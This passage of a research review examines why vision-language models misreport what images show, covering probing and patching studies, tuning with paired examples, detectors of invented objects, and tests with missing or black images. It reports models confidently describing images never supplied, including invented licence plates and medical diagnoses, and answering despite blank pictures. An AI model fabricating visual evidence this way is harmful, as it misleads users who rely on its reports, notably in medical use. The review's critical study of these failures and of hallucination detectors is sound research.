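They also found that the untuned model had more information about the actions than its answers showed. When they ranked photographs by its probability of "yes" for an action, it reached a mean average precision of 68.4, against 60.5 for a CLIP model specially trained on HICO. LLaVA-1.5 often had some evidence about the action, but its threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. Shifting its answers towards "no" is a reasonable remedy for that part of the problem.

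### FINER-Tuning: pairs that differ in one detail

Xiao and colleagues built training pairs for the errors that FINER tests. A language model extracts a phrase from a long caption, such as a car with a chrome bumper, and changes one object, attribute or relation in it, for instance to a yellow bumper. Each phrase then gives two training examples:

- Asked about the chrome bumper, the better answer confirms it. The worse one denies it and claims that the bumper is yellow.
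- Asked about the yellow bumper, the better answer denies it and gives the right colour. The worse one confirms it.

They trained four models with DPO on 40,000 to 160,000 such examples and kept MSCOCO and DOCCI photographs out of the training data. These are the paired accuracies on CompreCap before and after:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions with a false premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
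| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3% → 48.4% | 13.0% → 38.4% | 7.6% → 24.2% | 15.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% → 71.4% | 62.5% → 67.0% | 30.1% → 38.3% | 28.9% → 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0% → 77.1% | 72.5% → 78.9% | 49.8% → 64.1% | 23.5% → 34.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5% → 80.0% | 68.1% → 78.9% | 47.0% → 71.2% | 21.8% → 30.1% |

After tuning, InternVL3.5-14B gained 24.2 points on relations and overtook the untuned 38B version. It improved much less on the "what" questions, getting 30.1% of those pairs right, compared with 50.9% for the untuned 38B model.

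Part of the gain must come from practice with the format, because one of the five training question templates is the benchmark's own "Can you see … in this image?" Results on other tests are therefore more informative. The two InternVL models and Qwen2.5-VL improved on all eight other hallucination benchmarks the team ran. LLaVA-1.6 improved on six and lost about half a point on the other two, DASH and CRPE.

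But the large gain on relations mostly did not carry over to CRPE or AMBER. InternVL3.5-14B gained 2.4 points on CRPE's questions about the relation itself and lost 0.4 points on AMBER's relation questions. The exception was LLaVA-1.6, which rose from 58.7% to 78.8% on AMBER's relation questions but lost 0.9 points on CRPE's.

Results on HaloQuest's three groups of questions suggest that the training taught the models to challenge a question, with little sign that it improved how well they see. On questions with a false premise, LLaVA-1.6's score rose from 42.9 to 73.9, and the other three models also improved considerably. All four improved on questions that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. On visually difficult questions, two models' scores stayed the same and two fell by 0.6 points.

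HaloQuest's false premises mostly concern objects that don't exist, while FINER's "what" questions give a real object the wrong attribute. That may be why the tuned models do well on HaloQuest's false premises but still fail most of FINER's "what" questions.

### Which errors the pairs contain

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. The team trained InternVL3.5-8B on one kind of question at a time, with 160,000 examples in each case, and tested it on all four:

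| Training examples | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Objects only | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
| Attributes only | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| Relations only | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| "What" questions only | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| All four | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

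Training on objects raised accuracy on attributes by 4.5 points, nearly as much as training on attributes did (4.8). It raised accuracy on relations by 4.4 points, about a quarter of the 16.9 points from training on relations. So training pairs about objects can help with attributes, but relations and false premises need their own examples. Training on relations alone lowered accuracy on objects by 5 points. These results come from one model on one benchmark, and SENTINEL's results on AMBER suggest that contact relations may benefit more from object training than the relations in FINER do.

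A general shift towards "no" can't explain these gains, because a pair counts as correct only if the model also accepts the true version. When the team trained only on the false questions, accuracy on relations rose by 2.6 points instead of 14.3. Ordinary supervised training on the false questions alone lowered accuracy on RePOPE from 91.5% to 69.1%. Developers judged the older methods by captions and single yes/no questions, so a good part of the improvement there probably came from models saying less and answering "no" more often.

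The choice of base model still matters more than any of this tuning. After training on the right kind of examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 38.3% of FINER's relation pairs right on CompreCap, while InternVL3.5-8B got 49.8% right without such training.

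## Measurements inside the model: unseen, or seen and not reported?

Alzahrani and colleagues made models count more accurately by having them attend more to the parts in question, which suggests that a model's answer sometimes doesn't reflect all the evidence the model has. To check, researchers can read the vectors that a model computes between the image and the answer, or alter those vectors and see whether the answer changes.

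### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a model encodes the number of candles on a cake, a researcher could take the vector h at one layer for 1,000 photographs, label each with the true number, and train weights w and b to give each number k a score:

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

If the number with the highest score is correct for new photographs, the vectors contain information about how many candles there are. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe learned from labels the model never had. The probe may also rely on something that varies with the number of candles, such as how brightly they light the scene.

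The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step, which turns the last layer's vector into logits, to the vector from an earlier layer. For a picture of a blue banana, it might rank "yellow" above "blue" at layer 10 and "blue" above "yellow" from layer 20 on. The model wasn't trained to make its early layers readable in this way, so an answer that doesn't show up there may still be encoded in another form.

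In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a picture of a yellow banana and saves the vectors from one layer, then runs it on a picture of a blue banana and swaps the saved vectors in. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the swapped vectors have a causal effect on the answer. Swapping only the last token's vector tests whether the colour information has reached that position, while swapping the vectors for every token has nearly the same effect as showing the model the yellow banana.

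### A blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used all three tools on ten open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They had 493 pictures of familiar things in an unusual colour and 727 in which the usual size relation between two objects was reversed. For each picture there is a visual answer, such as "blue", and a prior answer, such as "yellow". With the logit lens, the team followed the difference between the two from layer to layer:

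gap = logit(blue) − logit(yellow)

In the colour pictures, the visual answer on average took a stable lead 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. A picture counted as a success if the visual answer was still ahead at the last layer.

To measure how strongly a model registered the unusual colour, they compared its vectors for the altered picture with those for a normal version:

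encoding strength = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖

They took this measurement before the visual answer pulled ahead. If the failures came from misperception, encoding strength should be lower in them than in the successes. These are the results for the three model families that the team tested in two sizes:

| Model | Colour pictures with the visual answer ahead at the last layer | Encoding strength, successes ÷ failures | Answers changed from visual to prior by patching all tokens | By patching image tokens only |
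| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-8B | 58% | 0.96 | 63% | 51% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87% | 0.99 | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75% | 1.02 | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96% | 0.96 | 84% | 84% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91% | 1.20 | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 91% | 0.81 | 73% | 73% |

Encoding strength was significantly lower in failures than in successes for only one of the ten models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and significantly higher for three others. For the seven smaller models together, encoding strength separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 52.8%, barely better than guessing. Linear probes were also about equally confident on successes and failures.

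This is good evidence that the models registered the change even when they answered with the usual colour. It is weaker evidence that they encoded "blue", because any difference between the pictures increases the distance between their vectors. The team acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test this more directly.

The logit comparison also seems to have counted many pictures as failures that InternVL2-8B got right. By that comparison, the model followed the image in 58% of the colour pictures. In a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6%, and the patching results imply about 80%. Counting correct answers as failures would make the model's successes and failures look more alike than they are.

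#### What predicts success

The team then ranked the seven smaller models by success rate. The ranking correlated at 0.847 with the size of the final gap but at only 0.198 with encoding strength. They concluded from this that the models see well but fail in "arbitration", the competition between the two answers.

The first correlation is almost true by definition. A success is a picture with a final gap above zero, so models with a larger average gap will nearly always have more successes, whatever produced the gap. We can learn little from the second correlation because the scale of the vectors differs so much between models. Encoding strength ranged from 3.80 for LLaVA-Next to 178.60 for DeepSeek-Janus, and larger numbers in a model's vectors don't necessarily mean it sees colour better. The comparison within each model avoids this problem and is much more informative.

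#### What patching changed

Patching all tokens with vectors from the normal picture changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visual answer to the prior one. But the first word of the answer depends only on the vectors from the patched layer onwards, so after such a swap the model has in effect been given a picture of a yellow banana, and "yellow" is a correct description of it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also point out that patching never changed an answer in the other direction. This was to be expected, because nothing in a picture of a yellow banana would lead a model to answer "blue".

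Swapping only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers from the visual one to the prior one, and swapping only the last token changed at most 1%. In most models, swapping the image tokens alone had nearly the full effect. At that depth, the colour information was still mainly in the image tokens and had not yet moved to where the model forms its answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, some of it had apparently already moved.

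These experiments show where the colour information was, but not why the model sometimes answered incorrectly anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to start from a picture the model got wrong and find a change that makes it answer "blue". The team came closest with steering, which adds the average difference between altered and normal pictures to the model's vectors. In three models, steering at the best of five layers raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The added vector pushes the model towards unusual colours in general, so a small gain doesn't prove that the right colour was already in the model's vectors.

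The results for size are less reliable. When the question was changed from which object is bigger to which is smaller, the answers agreed only 48% to 54% of the time, close to chance. The models may have been reacting to the word "bigger" more than to the picture.

### Counts that a probe can read

Counting has the most direct evidence of this kind. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the pictures showed one to nine simple objects on a white background. Some probes predicted the true number, others the number the model would state, and others whether the model's answer was wrong. Most types of probe scored above 80% (F1) on the true number, and scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. Scores for the true number also peaked at earlier layers than scores for the stated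 number, as if the model worked out a count and then changed it before answering.

However, a probe's overall score mixes pictures the model counted correctly with pictures it got wrong, and Qwen3-VL made relatively few errors. A probe can score well on such a model without finding the right number for any of the pictures the model miscounted.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the failures separately, using cases where Qwen models gave the usual number for the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues. A probe on at least one middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the true number in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In later layers, the usual number replaced the true one. The cases with this pattern fit the definition of override well. In the remaining 38% to 50%, the probes found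 no trace of the true number that strong, so the model may have misread the picture or answered without counting.

That is the closest thing to a measured split between the sources of error, but it is rough. The probes could pass the 50% mark at any of several layers, which gives them more chances to be right by luck. The study limited this by using only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new pictures. The probes could also err in the other direction, by missing a number that the model encodes in a form they don't pick up.

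Two related studies of quite different systems found count information inside models that was not fully reflected in their answers. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), linear probes read quantities with 100% accuracy at every layer of a very small model that could not output the number 75. In *RepProbe* (2026), which tests models on counting repeated actions in videos, a linear probe on the last layer was more accurate than the model's own answer. The model's output step is also a linear operation on the same vector, so it could have extracted the count too. It had not learned the right weights for counting, whereas the probe learned them from 1,000 labelled clips.

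#### Does the model use the information?

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested cause and effect by pushing the model's vector from the stated number towards the true one:

h′ = h + α · size(h) · (w_true − w_stated) / ‖w_true − w_stated‖

Here w_true and w_stated are the probe's weights for the two numbers. Within a certain range of strengths, pushing in this direction raised accuracy on all four sets of artificial pictures, while pushing in random directions lowered it. The probe's direction therefore does influence the answer. But choosing the direction requires knowing the true number, so the push itself supplies the information that the experiment is meant to find in the model. The push would probably help even a model that had never encoded the number.

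As a practical remedy, the program asks the model to try again when the third probe predicts an error, which doesn't require knowing the true number. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points, so in some cases the model could reach the right answer on a second attempt.

### A correct list and a wrong total

Outsiders can't read the vectors inside the largest commercial models, but the text these models write sometimes provides evidence. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to list every shape in a crowded artificial scene with its type and position, and then state how many there were of each type. For a scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed 173 entries, each matching a different real shape, but the totals it stated in the same response added up to 188.

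They repeated this with 50 scenes of 121 to 200 shapes. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 of them but then stated wrong totals for 19 of those 20. Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39, once the team counted its "diamonds" as squares, but stated wrong totals for all 39. When a program, rather than the model, counted the list entries, the average error per scene, summed over the five shape types, fell from 10.1 to 1.6 shapes for GPT-6.1 and from 18.5 to 5.4 for Sonnet.

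Here the model's totals contradict its own list, which breaks the first of the three standards for an honest description. The language prior is an unlikely cause, since a scene of random shapes has no usual number. The totals came after the list, so the model already had all 173 entries in its context as text and failed to add them up. A text-only model might make the same mistake with a long shopping list.

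The gap also depends on the task. On photographs with a single type of object, the two models' stated totals were about as accurate as their lists. On aerial photographs and document pages with several types, the lists were incomplete. GPT-6.1 listed 87% to 88% of the objects and Sonnet 68% to 83%. Even a correct count of the entries leaves out any object the model didn't list. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting, the stated totals were better than the lists, because most of its long lists degenerated into repeated or incomplete entries.

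### Looking in the right place

Attention is more indirect evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had drawn a box around the part of the picture that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, models attended much more to the patches inside the box than to the rest, even when their answers were wrong. They concluded that models often perceive the right visual evidence without using it.

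Attention shows where a model gets information from, but not what information it gets. Most of the experiments involved reading text in documents, receipts and street scenes. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misperceive an 8 as a 3.

The team also used the attention to improve the picture. Their program darkens everything that the deeper layers attend to weakly:

new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 · e) × old pixel

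where e is close to 1 for the patches that receive the most attention. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 points on average over eight models. For the four LLaVA and InternVL models, however, the team had technical trouble extracting attention and used Qwen2.5-VL's instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, thus came from another model's idea of where to look. It can't show that LLaVA had found the evidence itself.

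The gains of 4.6 to 6.5 points for the Qwen and Gemma models did come from their own attention, so these models had some information about where the answer was that they didn't fully use. But a darker background also removes clutter, which could help a model read the text more accurately in the first place.

### Blurring the part that matters

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), the test is whether an answer changes when the evidence for it becomes harder to see. A program finds the object that the question is about and blurs it. The study then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

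sensitivity = Σ p_clear · log(p_clear / p_blurred)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens and is zero if nothing changes. Across six open models and three benchmarks, sensitivity was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions. The models did respond to the image as a whole. When Zhang blurred the entire image in a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, sensitivity stayed below 0.05 for only 6% of the questions.

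To find out whether the blur was lost in the vision encoder, Zhang trained probes to tell blurred from clear versions of 83 low-sensitivity pictures. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, while the models changed their answers for only 2% to 11% of the pictures. Subtracting the second figure from the first, Zhang reports a gap of 66 to 71 points between what the encoder registers and what the model writes.

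This subtraction makes the gap look far too large. Random guessing would make the probe right half the time, so the gap would still be about 40 to 48 points even if the encoder had registered nothing. Zhang also picked the 83 pictures because blurring had barely affected Qwen3-VL's output, so the model's answers were bound to stay mostly the same.

A more basic difficulty is that blurring often shouldn't change the answer. If someone asks whether there is a cake and the blurred cake is still recognisable, "yes" remains correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth where its answers were least sensitive to blurring, and none in the most sensitive fifth. Errors were more common when sensitivity was low, but about nine in ten of the answers in the least sensitive fifth were right. On MMVP, which tests fine visual details, errors were more common when sensitivity was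 high, at 25% in the most sensitive fifth and 15% in the least sensitive.

The clearest failures occurred on 11 questions, where three models all gave confident wrong answers that hardly changed. On some of these questions, the models answered that a plainly visible object was absent. Even in these cases, a probe that detects blur doesn't show that the encoder had recognised the object.

### A planted concept

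All of these experiments look for evidence that a model has and doesn't report. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, asked the reverse question: if researchers plant a concept in a model's vectors, does the model report it as something in the picture? They computed a direction v for each of 150 concepts, such as "dog", and added it to the vectors:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

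With α at 0.2, the addition is a fifth as large as the original vector. They then asked the model to name the main object in the picture, say whether someone had injected a thought, and name that thought. The main results are for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with a plain grey picture:

| Where the concept enters | Model reports seeing it | Model reports an injection | Model names it correctly as a thought only |
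| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer tokens, α = 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Image tokens, layer 5, α = 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21, α = 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision encoder, α = 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |

The result in the first row is notable because the model reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. Given the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model named the concept in 3.3% of trials. None of the other five models clearly beat a baseline of this kind.

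Gemma's ability was also fragile. With an unrelated object in the picture, it correctly identified the planted thought in 2.7% of trials instead of 34.7%. When the team left out the sentence explaining that thoughts are separate from the picture, it reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials, up from 23%. When they asked about the injection before asking what was in the picture, it reported no injections. The information was still present in that case, since adding a further direction at a later layer brought correct identification back up to 38.7%.

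The lower three rows count less against the model than they seem to. If researchers change the image vectors so that they encode a dog, a model that reports a dog is accurately reporting the evidence it has, and the researchers have caused the misperception. In the first row, however, the picture's vectors are intact and still encode plain grey, so a model that reports seeing a dog has treated something from outside the picture as visual evidence.

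Injected concepts also appeared in ordinary captions. The test used 108 photographs and concepts that were not in them. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the concept, but 87% did after an injection into the image tokens and 42% did after a strong injection into the answer tokens. Yet "yes" answers to whether the object was in the picture rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random injections had a similar effect. A yes/no test would therefore have missed most of the errors in the captions.

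The study shows that Gemma only weakly distinguishes what it gets from the picture from what it gets elsewhere. But nobody plants concepts in a model during normal use, and the study doesn't show that natural errors arise in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree about the cause

In their banana study, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute errors to competition between answers, while Zhang and colleagues, in their work on VISOR, attribute errors about rubber, paper and leather to a poor visual signal. The disagreement is partly about names, because both groups predict errors from the difference between two logits at the last layer. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the visual signal, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat it as the outcome of arbitration. It already mixes visual information with the model's prior expectations, so it can't be used to separate the two.

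The earlier layers are more informative, but also easy to misread. For the difficult materials, Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio of the average margin to its spread fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the end, which they interpret as a sign that good evidence breaks down late. But a ratio of 35 means that the margin was almost identical for every picture, so it may reflect the wording of the question rather than clear visual evidence of the material.

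The choice of pictures probably explains more of the disagreement than the type of error does. A blue banana's colour is easy to see but conflicts with a strong expectation that bananas are yellow, so if a model gets it wrong, override is the likely cause. Whether a grey sole is rubber is hard to see, and the wording gives little reason to expect either answer, so misperception is a much more likely cause than it is for the banana. A study of faintly coloured objects in bad light might attribute colour errors to misperception too, and a study of wooden cars might attribute material errors to override.

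The result also depends on the method. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples can combine weak clues that the model never learned to use. Bendre and colleagues likewise used a probe at each layer to find out when information about an object's presence becomes available. Such probes tend to favour the conclusion that the model "knew". The logit lens has the opposite bias, because it misses anything that isn't yet in the form of an answer.

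For counts of familiar parts, override seems to explain at least half of the cases where the two Qwen models gave the usual number. For unusual colours, it is the most likely explanation, though the proof is incomplete. For materials, the evidence points to a mixture. None of these studies looked inside a model for the position of one object relative to another, so it is unknown whether a model that misreports where a cup is had the correct position internally.

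### Can internal signals warn the user?

If a model's vectors contain signs of an error, software could use them to flag doubtful statements. GLSim, Park and Li's method for detecting invented objects, is one of several attempts to do this. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven such detectors on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They also tested a very simple method that uses only how late in the caption a word appears.

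| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 81.3% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 81.2% |
| Position only | How late the word appears | 79.7% |
| GLSim | Similarity between the word and the image | 79.5% |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | 71.9% |

A word's position helps predict whether the object it names is invented, because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and invent more objects towards the end. To test whether the detectors relied on this pattern, the team deleted the sentences before a word, which moves it closer to the start, and measured how much the word's hallucination score dropped. As a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, which keeps the word in place. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 67% of the drop with GLSim,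 93% with SVAR and 98% with PAS.

The team also replaced the picture with a grey one after the model had written its caption. A detector that compares the words with the picture should then fail. SVAR and PAS worked almost as well as before, so they were hardly using the picture on this model. GLSim fell to just above chance, which suggests that it was using the picture.

When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, more of its invented objects appeared early in the caption, and SVAR and PAS dropped to nearly chance level. Someone who can't see a picture might well make such a request. On ordinary captions, combining all seven detectors with word position gave an AUROC of 89%, better than any one of them alone, so the detectors do add something to word position.

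Chen and colleagues tested only invented objects, but detectors for other errors could use similar shortcuts. Models miscount large numbers of objects more often than small ones, so a probe trained to predict counting errors, like the one El-Shangiti and colleagues used, could do fairly well just by estimating how many objects there are. Comparing the probe with a detector given only the number of objects would show how much the probe has learned about the errors themselves.

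## Tests of whether models admit what they cannot see

A model could make detectors less necessary by telling the user when a picture doesn't show the answer. Researchers test whether models do this by asking questions that the model has no evidence to answer. In the simplest test, they ask about a picture without supplying one.

### Descriptions of a missing picture

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. They tested late-2025 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common instruction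 to base statements on the visual evidence.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. These answers are unsupported assertions rather than misperceptions, because there was nothing to misread.

GPT-5 scored each answer by checking whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any answer that did neither counted as a description of something that wasn't there. A model that declined to interpret a scan for safety reasons, without mentioning the image, would also count as having described it. This may inflate the rate for medical questions a little, but it can't explain answers like the licence plate.

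People who use the companies' own chat apps may see this less often, because the models noticed the missing image more often there than through the programming interfaces that developers use. The difference disappeared when the message included the false line "Number of attachments: 1". That line misled the models about their input, but a failed upload could create the same mismatch. The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

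#### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This figure makes the images look less useful than they were, because a model that guesses at random also gets some answers right. We can correct for that by subtracting the accuracy of guessing, g, from both numbers:

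corrected score = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

The paper gives the necessary counts for three of the models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so g is 20%:

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
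| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Even the corrected scores are high for questions that are supposed to require a picture. But the counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy was 37.9% without images, and adding them raised it by 39.9 points.

High accuracy without images is stronger evidence of a flawed benchmark than of a dishonest model. The instructions referred to "the provided medical image" and required the model to select an answer, so it had no opportunity to say that the image was missing. The questions also contain clues to their answers. The team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat both the commercial models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

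On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the image was missing without notice. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model without a picture either guesses cautiously from the text or adopts a "false epistemic frame", in which it treats the picture as real and builds the rest of its answer on it. They distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations by this false frame, so even a correct answer can be a mirage. The evidence for two separate modes is thin, because it comes from one model and the added sentences also asked for reasons, which could change the accuracy by itself.

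### Could the same thing happen with a picture present?

A model that can describe a picture it never received might also ignore one it did receive. The output alone can't show this, because a description based on the prompt's wording may happen to fit the picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal vectors of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

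Researchers had each model answer questions with and without the image. They labeled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "normal" if the model objected, without the image, that it couldn't see anything. To keep a probe from just learning which topics go with which label, they had another model paraphrase each question four times and looked for cases where one version led to a mirage-like answer and another to a normal one.

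Linear probes trained on these pairs distinguished the two kinds of answer 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers reached 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The vectors therefore contain some information that the words don't, but in some comparisons the probes did only 1 to 3 points better.

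Another probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, did much better, with up to 98% accuracy. However, the labels also come from comparing those two runs. If the vectors from the run without an image include the model's reply, the probe only has to detect a refusal, which is how the team defined a normal answer.

The labels are also weak evidence of whether the model used the image. When asked whether a scan shows pneumonia, a model may guess "no" without the scan and correctly answer "no" after examining it. If the two answers are worded similarly, the second would be labeled mirage-like even though the model used the scan.

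Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two different causes. With "textual biases", the model answers from clues in the question. With "spurious images", it forms internal visual content that no picture supports and then describes that content. As evidence, they point to a set of radiology questions called VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. About 98% of the questions that produced mirage-like answers there seemed impossible to answer from the text, compared with 58% and 50% in the two other sets. They also measured how much a question's text helps the model find the correct answer a:

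text advantage = log p(a | question) − log p(a | "What is the answer?")

Ovis's average was negative on VQA-RAD (−0.41) and positive on the other two sets (1.20 and 0.30). So the text didn't lead the model to the right answer on VQA-RAD, but this doesn't show that the model had formed a false picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed that Gemma may report a planted concept as something it sees, but it is not yet known whether models produce such content on their own. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two causes as a hypothesis.

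### Black pictures

A black picture is a slightly different test, because the model receives an image and could truthfully describe it as black. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions each about ordinary photographs, then replaced every photograph with a black rectangle. The questions covered objects, positions, counts and general reasoning. Hong and Quan used three measures, one for each stage at which a model could fail to use the image.

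The first, latent anomaly detection (LAD), tests whether the black picture registers at all. It takes a set of fixed sentences a, such as "The image is completely black", and finds the largest rise in their average log-probability per token, S:

LAD = max over a of [ S(a | black picture) − S(a | photograph) ]

The second, the visual necessity score (VNS), measures how much the probabilities of the next token change when the picture goes black. It uses the formula that Zhang applied to blurred objects, averaged over the 30% of tokens where the change is largest. The third, the competition score (CS), is how much more probable the model's own reply is than the best of the fixed sentences:

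CS = S(reply | black picture) − S(best fixed sentence | black picture)

An earlier version of the paper used CS to decide whether a model had made something up, and reported that this happened in 75.9% of cases. That figure still circulates, but it is wrong. A model's own reply is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the reply is a refusal, so the rule counted 4,299 refusals as inventions. The corrected version looks at what the model actually answered:

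| Category | LAD above 1.5 | VNS above 1 | Reply | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers the question | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses or mentions the black picture | 47.8% |

These averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | Answered despite the black picture | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
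| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

The share of black pictures that got an answer rose from 45.8% to 76.4% between the 11B and 90B versions of Llama-3.2-Vision, but fell from 45.8% to 40.4% between the smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Hong and Quan's conclusion that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often therefore holds for Llama but not for Qwen2.5-VL. The larger Qwen model has more "visual sycophancy" only because answers moved into that category from "language shortcut". The newer Qwen3-VL models nearly always refused to answer, which Hong and Quan suspect is due to changes in the models' later training.

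The share of "visual sycophancy" differed little by type of question, at 29.1% for objects, 28.8% for counting and 25.1% for spatial questions. In a small human study, 20 of 25 replies classed as visual sycophancy contained no hint that anything was wrong with the picture.

The 28.1% may be too high. About a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is the correct answer for a black picture, but the judge may have counted some bare "no" replies as invented answers.

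#### Is "sycophancy" the right word?

In language model research, "sycophancy" means shifting answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. This experiment doesn't vary what the user wants. Hong and Quan acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that they don't mean the model seeks approval. They suggest that "akrasia", the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgement, would fit equally well.

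The evidence shows neither sycophancy nor akrasia. To show sycophancy, the researchers would have to compare how a model responds to a user who expects an answer and to one who would accept "I can't tell". Akrasia requires the model to judge that it should refuse, but LAD shows only that the black picture made certain sentences more probable. A probe could tell black pictures from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in every model, but the two are so different that this is very easy, and it doesn't show that the model represented the question as unanswerable.

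"Answering despite a registered blank" is a clumsier but more accurate description. The answer is an unsupported assertion, since a black picture contains nothing about the number of dogs in a park. It is also partly an override, because information that should have led to a refusal reached the model's output probabilities but did not stop the model from answering.

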